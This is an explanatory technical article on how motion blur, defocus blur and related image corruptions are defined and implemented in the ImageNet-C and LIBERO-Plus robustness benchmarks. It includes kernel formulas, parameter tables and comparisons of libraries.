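# Motion blur, defocus, zoom blur, glass blur and fog as image corruptions for testing vision models

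## What the five corruptions imitate and where they come from

An image corruption is an algorithm that degrades clean images to test a vision model, without using any information about that model. The tester runs the model on the clean images and then on the degraded copies, and counts how many more mistakes it makes on the copies. Motion blur, defocus blur, zoom blur, glass blur and fog all belong to ImageNet-C, a test set for image classifiers that Hendrycks and Dietterich presented in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). Fei, Wang and colleagues used versions of the same five to test robot control models in *LIBERO-Plus* (2025).

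### Pixels, kernels and points of light

A greyscale digital image is an array of numbers giving the brightness of each pixel. Low numbers are dark and high numbers are bright, and in most image files they run from 0 to 255. The textbook chapter *Linear Image Filtering* contains an 18-by-18-pixel grey photograph of a person walking in a street, along with all 324 of its numbers. A colour image has three arrays, called channels, one each for red, green and blue.

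Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. The small grid of weights is the kernel, and convolution means applying the same kernel at every position of the image. Here is a block of nine pixels from that street photograph, at the edge of the dark figure, next to a kernel that weights all nine equally:

$$
\begin{bmatrix}178 & 167 & 77\\ 150 & 89 & 61\\ 163 & 51 & 24\end{bmatrix}
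\qquad
\frac{1}{9}\begin{bmatrix}1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 1\\ 1 & 1 & 1\end{bmatrix}
$$

The nine values add up to 960, so the centre pixel changes from 89 to 960/9, or about 107. Doing the same calculation for the pixels to its left and right changes the middle row from 150, 89, 61 to 147, 107, 66. The largest step in that row falls from 61 grey levels to 41. The edge of the figure is still there, but it has lost contrast and spread sideways.

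In symbols, with $h$ for the kernel,

$$
\text{out}[n,m]=\sum_{k,l} h[n-k,\,m-l]\;\text{in}[k,l].
$$

The weight depends only on the distance and direction between the two pixels, not on their position in the image. (The minus signs mean that the kernel is mirrored before it is applied, which makes no difference for a symmetrical kernel like this one.) Because the weights add up to one, the image's overall brightness stays the same. For a colour image, the same kernel is usually applied to all three channels. The equal-weight kernel is the box filter, the simplest kernel in the companion chapter *Blur Filters*. A Gaussian kernel instead has weights that fall away from the centre along a bell curve, and its width is sigma, the standard deviation in pixels.

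Applying any kernel to an image that is black except for one bright pixel produces a copy of the kernel. A camera does something similar to a point of light. *Neighborhood operations and convolution*, a chapter from a course on image processing, gives the example of a distant streetlight photographed at night. At full zoom, the lamp is a soft blob a few pixels wide, because diffraction and imperfect glass spread its light before it reaches the sensor. The shape of that blob is the camera's point spread function, which a blur kernel approximates.

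Two of the five corruptions, defocus and motion blur, are approximated with a simple geometry, which *Examining the Impact of Blur on Recognition by Convolutional Networks* (Vasiljevic, Chakrabarti and Shakhnarovich, 2016) sets out. An out-of-focus lens spreads a point into an image of its own aperture, typically a disc, which grows with the object's distance from the plane of focus. Movement spreads the point along the path that the camera or the object traces during the exposure. Vasiljevic and colleagues acknowledge that using one kernel for a whole picture is a simplification, since objects at different depths go out of focus by different amounts and a rotating camera smears the corners differently from the centre.

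Zoom blur isn't a convolution. Zooming in moves pixels near the border further than pixels near the middle, and *Linear Image Filtering* explains that no convolution can change an image's scale. Glass blur, which moves pixels individually, and fog, which adds a pale, uneven haze, aren't plain convolutions either.

### From the scene to the file

Each of the five corruptions imitates an effect that arises somewhere between the object and the image file. Light from the object crosses the air, often passes through a window or protective cover, and goes through the lens. The sensor collects the light during the exposure, and the camera's electronics turn the result into a file.

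Fog acts in the air, where droplets scatter some light out of the line of sight and other light into it. Glass blur arises at a frosted or textured pane, which bends neighbouring rays in different directions, so they land in the wrong places. Defocus arises at the lens, when light from a point would converge in front of the sensor or behind it. Motion blur and zoom blur develop during the exposure. In *Image Sensing*, Nayar (2022) compares a pixel to a bucket that collects photons for a fixed exposure time. If the camera moves during that time, light from one point lands in a row of pixels; if the lens zooms, the rows point outward from the centre. Shortening the exposure reduces both kinds of blur.

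The sensor comes in only after that. Photons free electrons in the silicon, a circuit converts the electrons into a voltage, and a converter rounds the voltage to an integer. Most real sensor noise arises at this stage, and Nayar lists several sources. Photons arrive at random, which causes shot noise. The conversion circuit adds read noise, and the rounding adds quantization noise. Heat frees electrons even in the dark, and pixels differ slightly in how they respond to light.

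The camera then processes the image. *Camera Imaging Pipeline*, a set of lecture slides by Sengupta, gives a typical sequence of gain, noise reduction, demosaicing (filling in full colour, since each pixel sits behind a single-colour filter), white balance, colour adjustment and JPEG compression.

A corruption algorithm receives the finished image at the end of this path and imitates an event that should have happened several stages earlier. The order matters because movement in a real camera smears the light before the sensor adds grain, while the algorithm smears the grain too. Many cameras also record brightness non-linearly, so averaging stored pixel values is not quite the same as averaging light. In LIBERO-Plus, the clean images come from a simulator, with no physical lens or air.

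Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation* that the cause of a degradation matters even when the resulting images look alike. Defocus depends on aperture, depth and focus control, while motion blur depends on relative movement and shutter timing. The smoothing that a camera's software applies is often uniform across the frame. An object detector that copes with artificial Gaussian blur may therefore still fail on defocus or motion blur. Their taxonomy has four stages of origin: environment, sensor and optics, image processing, and data transfer. They assign fog to environment and the blurs to sensor and optics. That placement is debatable for glass blur, since the pane stands outside the camera. Becker and colleagues treat mixed cases as a matter of annotation convention and don't claim that their scheme is the only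 correct one.

### The label "sensor noise"

LIBERO-Plus is a test for vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It consists of 10,030 altered versions of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. The alterations fall into seven categories, including camera position, lighting and the wording of the instruction. The 1,601 tasks in the category Fei and colleagues call "sensor noise" use the five corruptions.

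The label is theirs, and it is misleading. None of the five is random noise from a sensor. Defocus blur, motion blur and zoom blur arise from optics or movement, glass blur from glass in front of the camera, and fog from the air. The two benchmarks also differ a little in what they set out to imitate:

| Corruption | Place on the path | Cause according to Hendrycks and Dietterich | Cause according to Fei and colleagues |
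|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | Exposure | Camera moving quickly | Relative motion of camera and scene |
| Defocus blur | Lens | Image out of focus | Defocus, imitated with a Gaussian kernel |
| Zoom blur | Exposure | Camera moving rapidly toward an object | Rapid zoom during the exposure |
| Glass blur | Window or cover | Frosted glass windows or panels | Textured glass |
| Fog | Air | Fog | Fog or haze |

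The difference over zoom blur is physical. A camera that moves forward enlarges near objects more than distant ones, while a zooming lens enlarges everything by the same factor. A "Noise" column in a table of LIBERO-Plus results reports how often robots succeeded under blur and fog, so it is not evidence about grainy images. ImageNet-C has a separate noise group of Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, but LIBERO-Plus uses none of them.

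### From blur studies to ImageNet-C

Systematic tests of blur on large image classifiers date from about 2016. In *Understanding How Image Quality Affects Deep Neural Networks* (2016), Dodge and Karam tested four networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 object categories. They took ten photographs from each category and degraded them with Gaussian blur, Gaussian noise, lower contrast and two kinds of compression. Blur and noise did by far the most damage. In one example, a Gaussian blur with a sigma of 2 pixels changed a network's prediction from "Persian cat" to "toy poodle". Dodge and Karam suspected that blur removes the textures the networks rely on.

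Vasiljevic and colleagues came closer to real optics. They used discs as blur kernels to imitate defocus, straight lines for subject motion, and 100 random curved paths for camera shake. They resized every photograph to a common scale before blurring it, so that kernel sizes were comparable across images. VGG-16 included the right category in its top five predictions for 90.9% of sharp photographs. This fell to 81.5% with a disc of radius 4 pixels and to 61.0% with a radius of 8. Camera shake lowered it to 69.0%, while a horizontal blur of 8 pixels lowered it only to 83.3%. The network's probabilities also spread more evenly over the categories as defocus increased, so its wrong answers on blurred images tended to have low confidence.

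Soon afterwards, *On Classification of Distorted Images with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) covered motion blur, defocus blur, Gaussian noise and a combination of them. It attributes the blurs to movement and poor focus, and the noise to poor light or a hot sensor. The LIBERO-Plus label later obscured this distinction between blur and noise.

Each team had picked its own corruptions and its own strengths, so a loss of accuracy in one paper said little about a loss in the next. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2018), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations*, proposed a fixed list, partly to prevent "moving goal posts and result cherry picking". The 2019 paper replaced this preprint and kept the list, which has 15 corruption types in four groups:

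- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Every corruption type has five numbered severity levels, each with fixed settings for the algorithm's parameters. Level 3 of one corruption may not be as strong as level 3 of another. This makes 75 test conditions, 25 of them from the five corruptions treated here. Applying all 75 conditions to the 50,000 ImageNet validation images produces 3.75 million images. Hendrycks and Dietterich added random variation within a level where possible, so each image gets its own fog cloud, for example.

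The set is meant for testing only, because its creators wanted to know how models cope with corruptions they weren't trained on. The preprint ruled out training on any of the 75 conditions. The 2019 paper only discourages such training and asks researchers to declare it. The preprint also warns that results on corrupted images of 32 by 32 pixels did not predict robustness on larger ones. The 2019 release nevertheless included a version for CIFAR-10, whose images are that size.

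### Average-case robustness

Hendrycks and Dietterich define the corruption robustness of a classifier $f$ as its expected accuracy over a set of corruptions $C$:

$$
\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\,\mathbb{P}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big]
$$

The classifier receives each image $x$ after corruption $c$, and its answer is correct if it matches the image's label $y$. The share of correct answers over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ is the accuracy under that corruption, and the outer expectation averages this accuracy over corruptions, weighted by how often each occurs. Adversarial robustness is instead accuracy in the worst case, when an attacker who knows the classifier picks the most harmful small change to each image.

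The average depends on how common each corruption is. Suppose a classifier is right on 80% of foggy images and 40% of motion-blurred ones. If the two conditions are equally common, its robustness is 60%, and if fog is nine times as common, it is 76%. In principle, the frequencies should approximate those in the real world. ImageNet-C's summary score, the mean Corruption Error, instead gives all 15 types equal weight, so frosted glass counts as much as motion blur whether the camera is in a phone, a car or a robot.

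## Motion blur

Movement during the exposure spreads the light from a point in the scene along a path of pixels. Each pixel's share of the light depends on how long the point's image stays there. If the image moves at constant speed in a straight line, the shares are equal and the point becomes a uniform streak. In a streak 10 pixels long, each pixel gets a tenth of the light.

### How long the streak is

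For a camera that moves sideways past a still scene, the length of the streak in pixels is

$$
L=\frac{v\,t\,f}{Z}
$$

where $v$ is the speed, $t$ the exposure time, $f$ the focal length in pixels and $Z$ the distance to the object. (The focal length in pixels is the ordinary focal length divided by the width of one pixel on the sensor.) The formula also covers an object that moves sideways in front of a still camera.

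A camera on a robot arm that moves sideways at 0.5 metres per second travels 5 millimetres during a 10-millisecond exposure. That is one sixtieth of the distance to an object 0.3 metres away, so the object blurs across one sixtieth of the focal length. With a focal length of 200 pixels, which gives an image 224 pixels wide a field of view of just under 60 degrees, the blur is about 3.3 pixels long.

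Doubling the speed or the exposure time doubles the streak, while doubling the distance halves it, so the same movement blurs a cup on the table more than the wall behind it. When the camera rotates instead, the streak near the middle of the image is roughly the angle in radians times the focal length, whatever the distance. Rotating at one radian (57 degrees) per second would blur everything there by 2 pixels in the same exposure.

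Poor light increases motion blur because the camera needs a longer exposure. At 30 frames per second, the exposure can last at most about 33 milliseconds, which would lengthen the robot arm's blur from 3.3 pixels to 11.

### The ImageNet-C routine

Hendrycks and Dietterich made their motion-blurred images with ImageMagick, an open-source image-processing program, which they called from Python through the Wand library. Their code (Hugging Face hosts a copy) passes a radius, a sigma and an angle to ImageMagick's motion blur function. The severity level sets the radius and sigma, and the angle is random, between −45 and 45 degrees.

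ImageMagick's *effect.c*, the source file that contains the function, describes the kernel as a Gaussian. It is really half of one. In version 7.1.2 the weights are

$$
w_i=\frac{e^{-i^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j=0}^{2r}e^{-j^2/2\sigma^2}},\qquad i=0,1,2,\dots,2r
$$

for radius $r$, which makes $2r+1$ weights. The index starts at zero, at the peak of the bell curve, so the kernel has no other side. Each output pixel is then a weighted average of the input pixels along a line that starts at its own position:

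$$
\text{out}(x,y)=\sum_{i=0}^{2r} w_i\;\text{in}(x+i\cos\theta,\;y+i\sin\theta)
$$

with the positions rounded to whole pixels. At level 1, where the radius is 10 and sigma is 3, the first seven of the 21 weights are 0.235, 0.222, 0.188, 0.142, 0.097, 0.059 and 0.032. Together they make up 97% of the total. The last ten contribute less than a tenth of one percent.

A point of light therefore becomes a comet-like streak, brightest at its original position and fading to one side. To produce this shape, a camera would have to be already moving when the exposure began and then speed up more and more sharply, or go through the same speeds in reverse. A camera moving at constant speed would not produce it.

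### What radius and sigma mean

Sigma almost entirely determines the size of the blur. The first number, the radius, only sets where the kernel's tail is cut off, which removes very little of the weight. The largest loss is about 1%, at level 4, where the kernel stops at 2.5 sigma. Levels 2, 3 and 4 all use the same radius.

To compare the kernel with a physical streak, one can look for the uniform streak with the same spread. A uniform streak of length $L$ has a standard deviation of $L/\sqrt{12}$. Half a Gaussian has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{1-2/\pi}$, or about $0.60\sigma$. Setting the two equal gives

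$$
L\approx 2.1\,\sigma .
$$

The centre of the light also moves, since all the weight lies on one side of the starting point. The average of a half-Gaussian is $\sigma\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the displacement is about $0.8\sigma$. That would be 12 pixels at level 5. Summing the actual weights gives slightly less, because the kernel consists of whole pixels and ends early:

| Severity level | Radius | Sigma | Number of weights | Equivalent uniform streak (pixels) | Displacement (pixels) |
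|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 21 | 7 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 15 | 5 | 31 | 11 | 3.7 |
| 3 | 15 | 8 | 31 | 17 | 6.1 |
| 4 | 15 | 12 | 31 | 24 | 9.0 |
| 5 | 20 | 15 | 41 | 30 | 11.4 |

With these lengths, the exposure formula converts a severity level into a movement. The robot arm above produces 3.3 pixels of blur, about half of level 1. To reach level 5, the arm would have to move at 4.5 metres per second, or the camera would have to expose each picture for 90 milliseconds, which is impossible at 30 frames per second. The upper levels are more plausible for a hand-held camera in a dark room than for a slow arm in a well-lit one.

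LIBERO-Plus, the robot benchmark by Fei and colleagues, uses a wider range, from radius 5 and sigma 2 at the weakest setting to radius 35 and sigma 20 at the strongest, again with a random angle within ±45 degrees. Its parameter table gives only these two endpoints and doesn't name the software, though ImageMagick's function also takes radius, sigma and angle. If the benchmark uses ImageMagick's kernel, the equivalent streak grows from about 4 to 42 pixels and the displacement from 1.3 to 15.6 pixels. A symmetric Gaussian with the same parameters would produce streaks of 7 to 57 pixels and no displacement.

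All these parameters are in pixels, so their effect depends on the size of the image. A streak of 42 pixels covers a sixth of an image 256 pixels wide and a third of one 128 pixels wide. For small images, the ImageNet-C code has separate settings, which YAMLE, a Python library with an adapted version of that code, lists side by side:

| Severity level | Radius and sigma, 64-pixel images | Radius and sigma, 32-pixel images |
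|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10, 1 | 6, 1 |
| 2 | 10, 1.5 | 6, 1.5 |
| 3 | 10, 2 | 6, 2 |
| 4 | 10, 2.5 | 8, 2 |
| 5 | 12, 3 | 9, 2.5 |

Sigma scales only roughly with image width. At level 5, it is 6.7% of the width for a 224-pixel image, 4.7% for a 64-pixel image and 7.8% for a 32-pixel image.

### Why the displacement matters

Motion blur always shifts the content left, because each output pixel is computed from pixels further to the right. The random angle, between −45 and 45 degrees, adds a shift up or down but never reverses the leftward one. At level 5, the leftward shift ranges from 8 to 11.4 pixels and averages about 10, while the vertical shift averages zero. Near the right border, the kernel extends up to 40 pixels past the edge of the image, where ImageMagick fills in the missing pixels.

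The displacement hardly matters for classifying an object. A photograph of a cat has the same correct label wherever the cat is in the frame, and ImageNet-C's labels contain no positions. The loss of detail can still make the cat unrecognisable.

Motion blur may lower detection scores for small objects partly because the labels no longer fit the image. Detection benchmarks commonly accept a predicted box if its overlap with the labelled box is at least half of their combined area. Suppose a detector finds a 30-pixel-wide object in a level 5 image with horizontal blur and draws a box of exactly the right size around the centre of the smear. That box is displaced 11.4 pixels from the labelled one, so the overlap is 45% of the combined area and the benchmark counts a miss. For an object 100 pixels wide, the same displacement leaves an overlap of 80%, and the box is accepted.

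In the example geometry, with the object 0.3 metres away and a focal length of 200 pixels, a displacement of 15.6 pixels corresponds to 2.3 centimetres, enough for a robot's gripper to miss the handle of a cup. The effect on the robot depends on what its model has learned. The robot will reach for the wrong place if the model relies on where the cup appears in the frame, but if the model compares the gripper with the cup in the same image, the gap between them is unchanged because both have moved by the same amount.

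A one-sided streak can be physically realistic. If the sharp image shows the scene at the start of the exposure, real movement also smears everything to one side of its original position. A fair test would then need labels for a stated moment, such as the middle of the exposure, but corruption benchmarks normally keep the sharp image's labels. A symmetric kernel avoids this mismatch, as does shifting the blurred image back by the average displacement.

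### Same parameters, different images

ImageMagick is awkward to install alongside a Python program, and several developers have replaced it. YAMLE's version takes the same radius and sigma but builds a full, symmetric Gaussian with $2r+1$ weights, centred on the pixel. This removes the displacement and lengthens the streak to about 10, 17, 24, 28 and 36 pixels at the five levels, compared with 7, 11, 17, 24 and 30 in ImageMagick.

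With the symmetric kernel, the radius also limits the length of the streak. At level 5, the kernel reaches only 20 pixels to each side, or 1.3 sigma, which cuts off a good part of the bell curve. Without that limit, the streak would be 52 pixels long. From level 3 to level 4, sigma rises by half, from 8 to 12, but the radius stays at 15, so the streak grows only from 24 to 28 pixels.

YAMLE's streaks also differ in direction from ImageMagick's, lying within 45 degrees of the vertical rather than the horizontal. The code places the weights in the middle column of a square grid, although it names the grid `horizontal_kernel`, and then rotates the grid by the random angle. The difference may not matter much for a classifier of everyday photographs. It could matter for upright objects such as bottles and lamp posts, because a horizontal streak blurs their long edges while a vertical one mostly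 preserves them. The code also doesn't rescale the weights after the rotation, so the overall brightness can change slightly.

A third design is a uniform line, which is the blur produced by motion at constant speed. Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, use a $k \times k$ grid with $1/k$ in every cell of the middle row and zeros elsewhere. They draw $k$ at random from 15 to 34 for each image, and the streak is always horizontal. By length alone, the blur ranges from just below ImageNet-C's level 3 to just above its level 5. But one of their four datasets is based on nuScenes, whose camera images are 1,600 pixels wide, so 34 pixels cover only 2% of the width, compared with 15% for an ImageNet-C image.

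Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reshaping Action Error Distributions for Reliable Vision-Language-Action Models*, apply the same kind of kernel to images for robot control, with $k=5$. This streak is shorter than ImageNet-C's level 1, close to the bottom of the LIBERO-Plus range, and near the 3.3 pixels of the slow robot arm. Both their paper and LIBERO-Plus report results under "motion blur", although their streaks may differ in length by a factor of eight.

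The three designs blur a single bright pixel on a black background differently. With radius 20 and sigma 15, ImageMagick leaves 5.2% of the pixel's value at the original position, with a tail to the left. A symmetric Gaussian leaves 3.2% there and fades in both directions. A uniform line spreads the value evenly over the same 41 pixels, with 2.4% at each.

Some libraries let the user choose which way the streak extends. Albumentations' *MotionBlur* has a direction setting from −1 to 1, where −1 extends the streak only backward from the pixel, 1 extends it only forward and 0 spreads it equally both ways. By default it picks a direction at random, may also move the whole kernel off centre, and uses kernels of just 3 to 7 pixels. Kornia, a library for image processing with neural networks, has a similar setting, with 0 for a uniform streak. *imagecorruptions 1.1.2*, a package from Michaelis,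 Mitzkus and colleagues, keeps the ImageNet-C corruptions but drops ImageMagick, reimplements motion blur and accepts images of any size and shape.

ImageMagick's motion blur has changed between versions. On the ImageMagick forum, in *feedback on fix to motion-bur in IM 6.4.1-0*, fmw42 compared that version's motion blur with a uniform line of 15 pixels and got a close match with a radius of 7 and a sigma of 0. The blur was centred and had equal weights. A site administrator replied that the function used sigma only if the radius was zero. Under that rule, ImageNet-C's levels 2, 3 and 4 would have been the same corruption, a centred streak of 31 pixels. The current source code does use sigma, so the old behaviour doesn't predict present results, but the change is a good reason to record the software version along with the parameters.

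### What the kernels omit

All of these kernels are straight lines. A hand or a vibrating robot rarely moves in a straight line, even for a few hundredths of a second, and the streak of a lamp in a shaky photograph often has bends and loops. Vasiljevic and colleagues included curved paths in their camera-shake kernels. A kernel generator on Hugging Face has an intensity setting that ranges from 0 for a straight line to 1 for a highly irregular path that often crosses itself. An irregular kernel destroys detail in several directions, while a straight one leaves edges parallel to it almost intact, and a model may be able to rely on those edges.

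The kernels also blur the whole picture equally, as if it were one moving object. When a robot arm passes in front of a fixed camera, the arm blurs and the table behind it stays sharp. If the camera is mounted on the wrist, the gripper moves with it and stays sharp while the table blurs. A robot also usually slows down before it grasps something, so the blur shrinks when precision matters, but a corruption with fixed parameters stays equally strong throughout.

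The kernels do not account for gamma encoding, the non-linear scale on which cameras store brightness. ImageMagick's function and YAMLE's both average the stored values directly. Suppose a pixel is black (0) for half of the exposure and white (255) for the other half. Averaging the stored values gives about 128, but a camera that averages the light first and then encodes it with the common sRGB curve would store 188.

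This shortcut affects small bright lights most. If a white pixel on a black background smears evenly over 30 pixels, averaging the stored values leaves each of them at 8 or 9, which is almost black. Averaging the light gives 51, which is clearly visible. Headlights and lamps are often brighter than the file can record, because stored values stop at 255. A lamp ten times as bright as that limit would leave a trail with a value of about 156 in a real photograph.

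## Defocus blur

A camera lens focuses on one distance at a time, and a lens with a round aperture spreads a point at any other distance into a disc. The size of the disc depends on the lens, the distance it is focused on and the distance to the point.

### How wide the disc is

An ideal thin lens with focal length $f$ gathers the light from a point at distance $d$ at a distance $s$ behind the lens, where $1/f = 1/d + 1/s$. To focus on objects at distance $d_f$, the camera puts its sensor at the matching distance $s_f$. The light from the point leaves the lens as a cone. The base of the cone is the aperture, with diameter $A$, and its tip lies at $s$. The sensor cuts through the cone at $s_f$ instead, and similar triangles give the diameter of the cut:

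$$
c = A\,\frac{|s_f-s|}{s} = A\cdot\frac{|d-d_f|}{d}\cdot\frac{f}{d_f-f}
$$

When a small camera with a focal length of 4 mm and an aperture 2 mm wide is focused at 1 metre, its sensor is 4.016 mm behind the lens. Light from a point on an object 0.3 metres away converges 4.054 mm behind the lens, so it forms a disc 0.0187 mm wide on the sensor. That is about 6 pixels if each pixel is 0.003 mm wide.

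When $d_f$ is much larger than $f$, the formula simplifies to

$$
c_{\text{pixels}} \approx A\,F\,\left|\frac{1}{d}-\frac{1}{d_f}\right|
$$

where $F$ is the focal length in pixels. The last factor is the defocus in dioptres, the unit on a prescription for glasses. *Description and Evaluation of a Visual Acuity Assessment Paradigm* applies the same relation to the eye. With a pupil of 4 mm and a 1,080-pixel image 35 cm high, seen from 2 metres, one dioptre of defocus corresponds to a disc with a radius of 12 pixels.

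Because the formula depends on reciprocals of distance, blur grows much faster in front of the focal plane than behind it. With the focus at 1 metre, an object at 0.3 metres is 2.3 dioptres out of focus, while the horizon is only 1 dioptre out. Halving the aperture's diameter halves the diameter of the blur disc but lets in a quarter of the light, so the camera needs four times the exposure time and produces four times as much motion blur.

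### The ImageNet-C disc

The ImageNet-C routine, which YAMLE reproduces, draws this disc on a grid of pixels. For a radius of up to 8 pixels the grid has 17 by 17 cells, and for a larger radius it is just big enough to hold the disc. The routine sets each cell to one if its centre lies within the radius and to zero otherwise, then divides every cell by the number of ones so that the weights add up to one.

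A disc made of whole pixels has a jagged rim, so the next step softens it with a very small Gaussian, whose sigma is the second parameter, "alias blur". The routine then convolves the red, green and blue channels separately with the resulting kernel and clips the result to the valid range. Because the disc is symmetrical, the blur doesn't shift the image content, unlike the ImageMagick version of motion blur.

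| Severity level | Radius (pixels) | Alias blur (sigma) | Pixels in the disc | Object distance that gives this disc in the example below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.1 | 29 | 6.3 cm |
| 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 49 | 4.8 cm |
| 3 | 6 | 0.5 | 113 | 3.2 cm |
| 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 197 | 2.4 cm |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 317 | 2.0 cm |

The alias blur barely changes the disc. At level 1, its sigma of 0.1 is too small to smooth the jagged rim. With a sigma of 0.5, each pixel of the disc keeps 62% of its weight and passes about 8% to each of its four direct neighbours, which changes only the rim. At levels 4 and 5, the disc touches the edge of its grid. The default border handling in OpenCV, the library that applies this blur, then makes the weights add up to about 1.01, which brightens the whole image by about 1%.

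The last column of the table uses the small camera from above, with its picture reduced from about 1,500 to 224 pixels wide. This gives it a focal length of 200 pixels, like the robot camera in the section on motion blur. The 6-pixel disc of the object at 0.3 metres shrinks to less than 1 pixel. An object would have to come within 6.3 cm of the lens to produce even level 1 blur. A fault in the focus mechanism is a more likely cause. If the lens were stuck at a focus distance of 5 cm, the blur of the object at 0.3 metres would spread across 7 pixels, slightly more than level 1.

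Larger cameras blur more, but even a 50 mm lens with a 25 mm aperture, focused on a face 1 metre away, spreads a point on the horizon over only 1.3 mm of a sensor 36 mm wide. That is 8 pixels in a picture 224 pixels wide, or level 2, and it affects the background rather than the face. Müller, Braun and Keuper (2023), in *Classification robustness to common optical aberrations*, also expect real blur kernels to be smaller than those in ImageNet-C, which they regard as an upper bound for an entire image. They make an exception for small objects. A pedestrian in a street scene may be only tens of pixels tall, so even a modest blur is large relative to the person.

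For small images the code uses smaller radii, and the disc nearly disappears:

| Severity level | Radius and alias blur, 64-pixel images | Radius and alias blur, 32-pixel images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.3, 0.4 |
| 2 | 1, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.5, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.6 |
| 4 | 2.5, 0.01 | 1, 0.2 |
| 5 | 3, 0.1 | 1.5, 0.1 |

For 32-pixel images, the disc has a radius below 1 at levels 1 to 3, so it contains a single pixel and the alias blur does all the blurring. Defocus blur at these levels is a Gaussian blur on a 3-by-3 pixel grid. At level 5, the disc fills all nine cells of a 3-by-3 grid and acts as a box filter.

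### A Gaussian in place of the disc

Many programmers imitate defocus with a Gaussian kernel instead. It has one parameter, every image library includes it, and it is fast because blurring the rows and then the columns gives the same result as applying the full two-dimensional kernel. LIBERO-Plus, by Fei and colleagues, does this, with sigma rising from 1 pixel at the weakest setting to 10 at the strongest. ImageNet-C includes Gaussian blur as an extra corruption outside its main 15, with sigma values of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, so the same level number can mean a different sigma in the two benchmarks.

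To compare a Gaussian with a disc, one can match their variance, meaning the average squared distance of the light from the centre along one axis. For a uniform disc of radius $R$, the average squared distance in all directions is

$$
\int_0^R r^2\,\frac{2r}{R^2}\,dr=\frac{R^2}{2}
$$

Half of this belongs to the horizontal axis and half to the vertical, so the variance along each is $R^2/4$. The variance of a Gaussian along each axis is $\sigma^2$. Setting the two equal gives

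$$
\sigma=\frac{R}{2}
$$

Lee, Kim and Cho (2026) use the same conversion in *Realistic Compound-Lens Defocus Blur Synthesis*. Matching the stripe width at which half the contrast remains would give 0.53 times the radius, so the choice of criterion makes little difference.

By this rule, the five ImageNet-C discs correspond to sigmas of 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The LIBERO-Plus range corresponds to discs with radii from 2 to 20 pixels, so it starts below ImageNet-C's level 1 and ends at twice the radius of level 5.

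A disc and a Gaussian with the same variance spread a point of light differently. The disc turns a distant lamp into an evenly lit circle with a clear edge, as in the background of many night photographs. The Gaussian turns it into a soft glow that is twice as bright at its centre as the circle, with 13.5% of the light falling outside the circle's edge. *Optimizing Camera Exposure Time for Automotive Applications* chooses a disc over a Gaussian as the better representation of defocus. Wen, Peng and colleagues (2025) include both kernels as separate corruptions in *RoHOI*, a test of how well models recognise what people are doing with objects. They attribute the disc's effect to the lens and the Gaussian's to signal processing.

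### What each kernel does to fine detail

The conversion leaves out a larger difference, in spatial frequency. Any image is a sum of striped patterns of different widths, directions and strengths. A pattern's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats per pixel, so stripes that repeat every 20 pixels have a frequency of 0.05 cycles per pixel. The highest frequency an image can hold is 0.5, where bright and dark pixels alternate. Low frequencies carry broad shapes, and high frequencies carry texture and crisp edges.

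Convolution with a disc or a Gaussian leaves the width and direction of the stripes unchanged and multiplies their contrast by a factor. For a frequency $u$, the factors are

$$
H_{\text{disc}}(u)=\frac{2J_1(2\pi R u)}{2\pi R u},\qquad
H_{\text{Gauss}}(u)=e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2u^2}
$$

$J_1$ is a Bessel function, a wave that swings above and below zero with decreasing height. The disc's factor therefore passes through zero again and again and is negative in between. The Gaussian's factor shrinks steadily and never reaches zero. For a disc of radius 10, the size at level 5, and the matching Gaussian with a sigma of 5, the remaining contrast is:

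| Stripes repeat every | Disc | Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 40 pixels | 72% | 73% |
| 24 pixels | 36% | 42% |
| 16.4 pixels | 0% | 16% |
| 12.2 pixels | 13%, reversed | 4% |
| 9.0 pixels | 0% | 0.2% |
| 7.5 pixels | 6% | 0.01% |

The disc and Gaussian kernels are interchangeable for broad shapes, but they differ considerably for stripes that repeat at intervals shorter than about 1.6 times the disc's radius. The disc completely erases stripes of certain widths and preserves some finer stripes that the Gaussian removes.

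"Reversed" means that bright stripes come out dark and dark stripes come out bright. A one-dimensional average shows how this happens. Suppose the stripes are 5 pixels wide, so the pattern repeats every 10 pixels, and each output pixel is the average of 15 neighbouring pixels in a row. The 15 pixels centred on a bright stripe include that stripe and the dark stripes on both sides, so 10 of them are dark, while 10 of the 15 centred on a dark stripe are bright. The bright stripe therefore comes out darker than the dark one. An average over exactly 10 pixels turns the pattern uniformly grey, because it always covers 5 bright and 5 dark pixels.

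In optics, the reappearance of stripes beyond the first zero is called spurious resolution, an effect that Gaussian blur can't produce. *Blur Unblurred*, a tutorial for vision researchers, demonstrates it with a pattern whose stripes get steadily finer from left to right. Under real defocus, the stripes fade out, return with light and dark swapped, fade again and return the right way round. People can therefore detect a fine grating even when the blur disc is much wider than its stripes.

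An experiment on human eyesight suggests that the difference between defocus and Gaussian blur matters in practice. *Dioptric blur is not fully reflected by VEP-based visual acuity estimates* compares a test in which people report where the gap in a ring is with one in which electrodes record the brain's response to a checkerboard. Under defocus, the electrode test estimated sharper eyesight than the ring test, by an amount that varied between people. Under Gaussian blur, the two tests agreed. Spurious resolution probably explains the discrepancy, because it leaves parts of the checkerboard visible even when the pattern is badly degraded.

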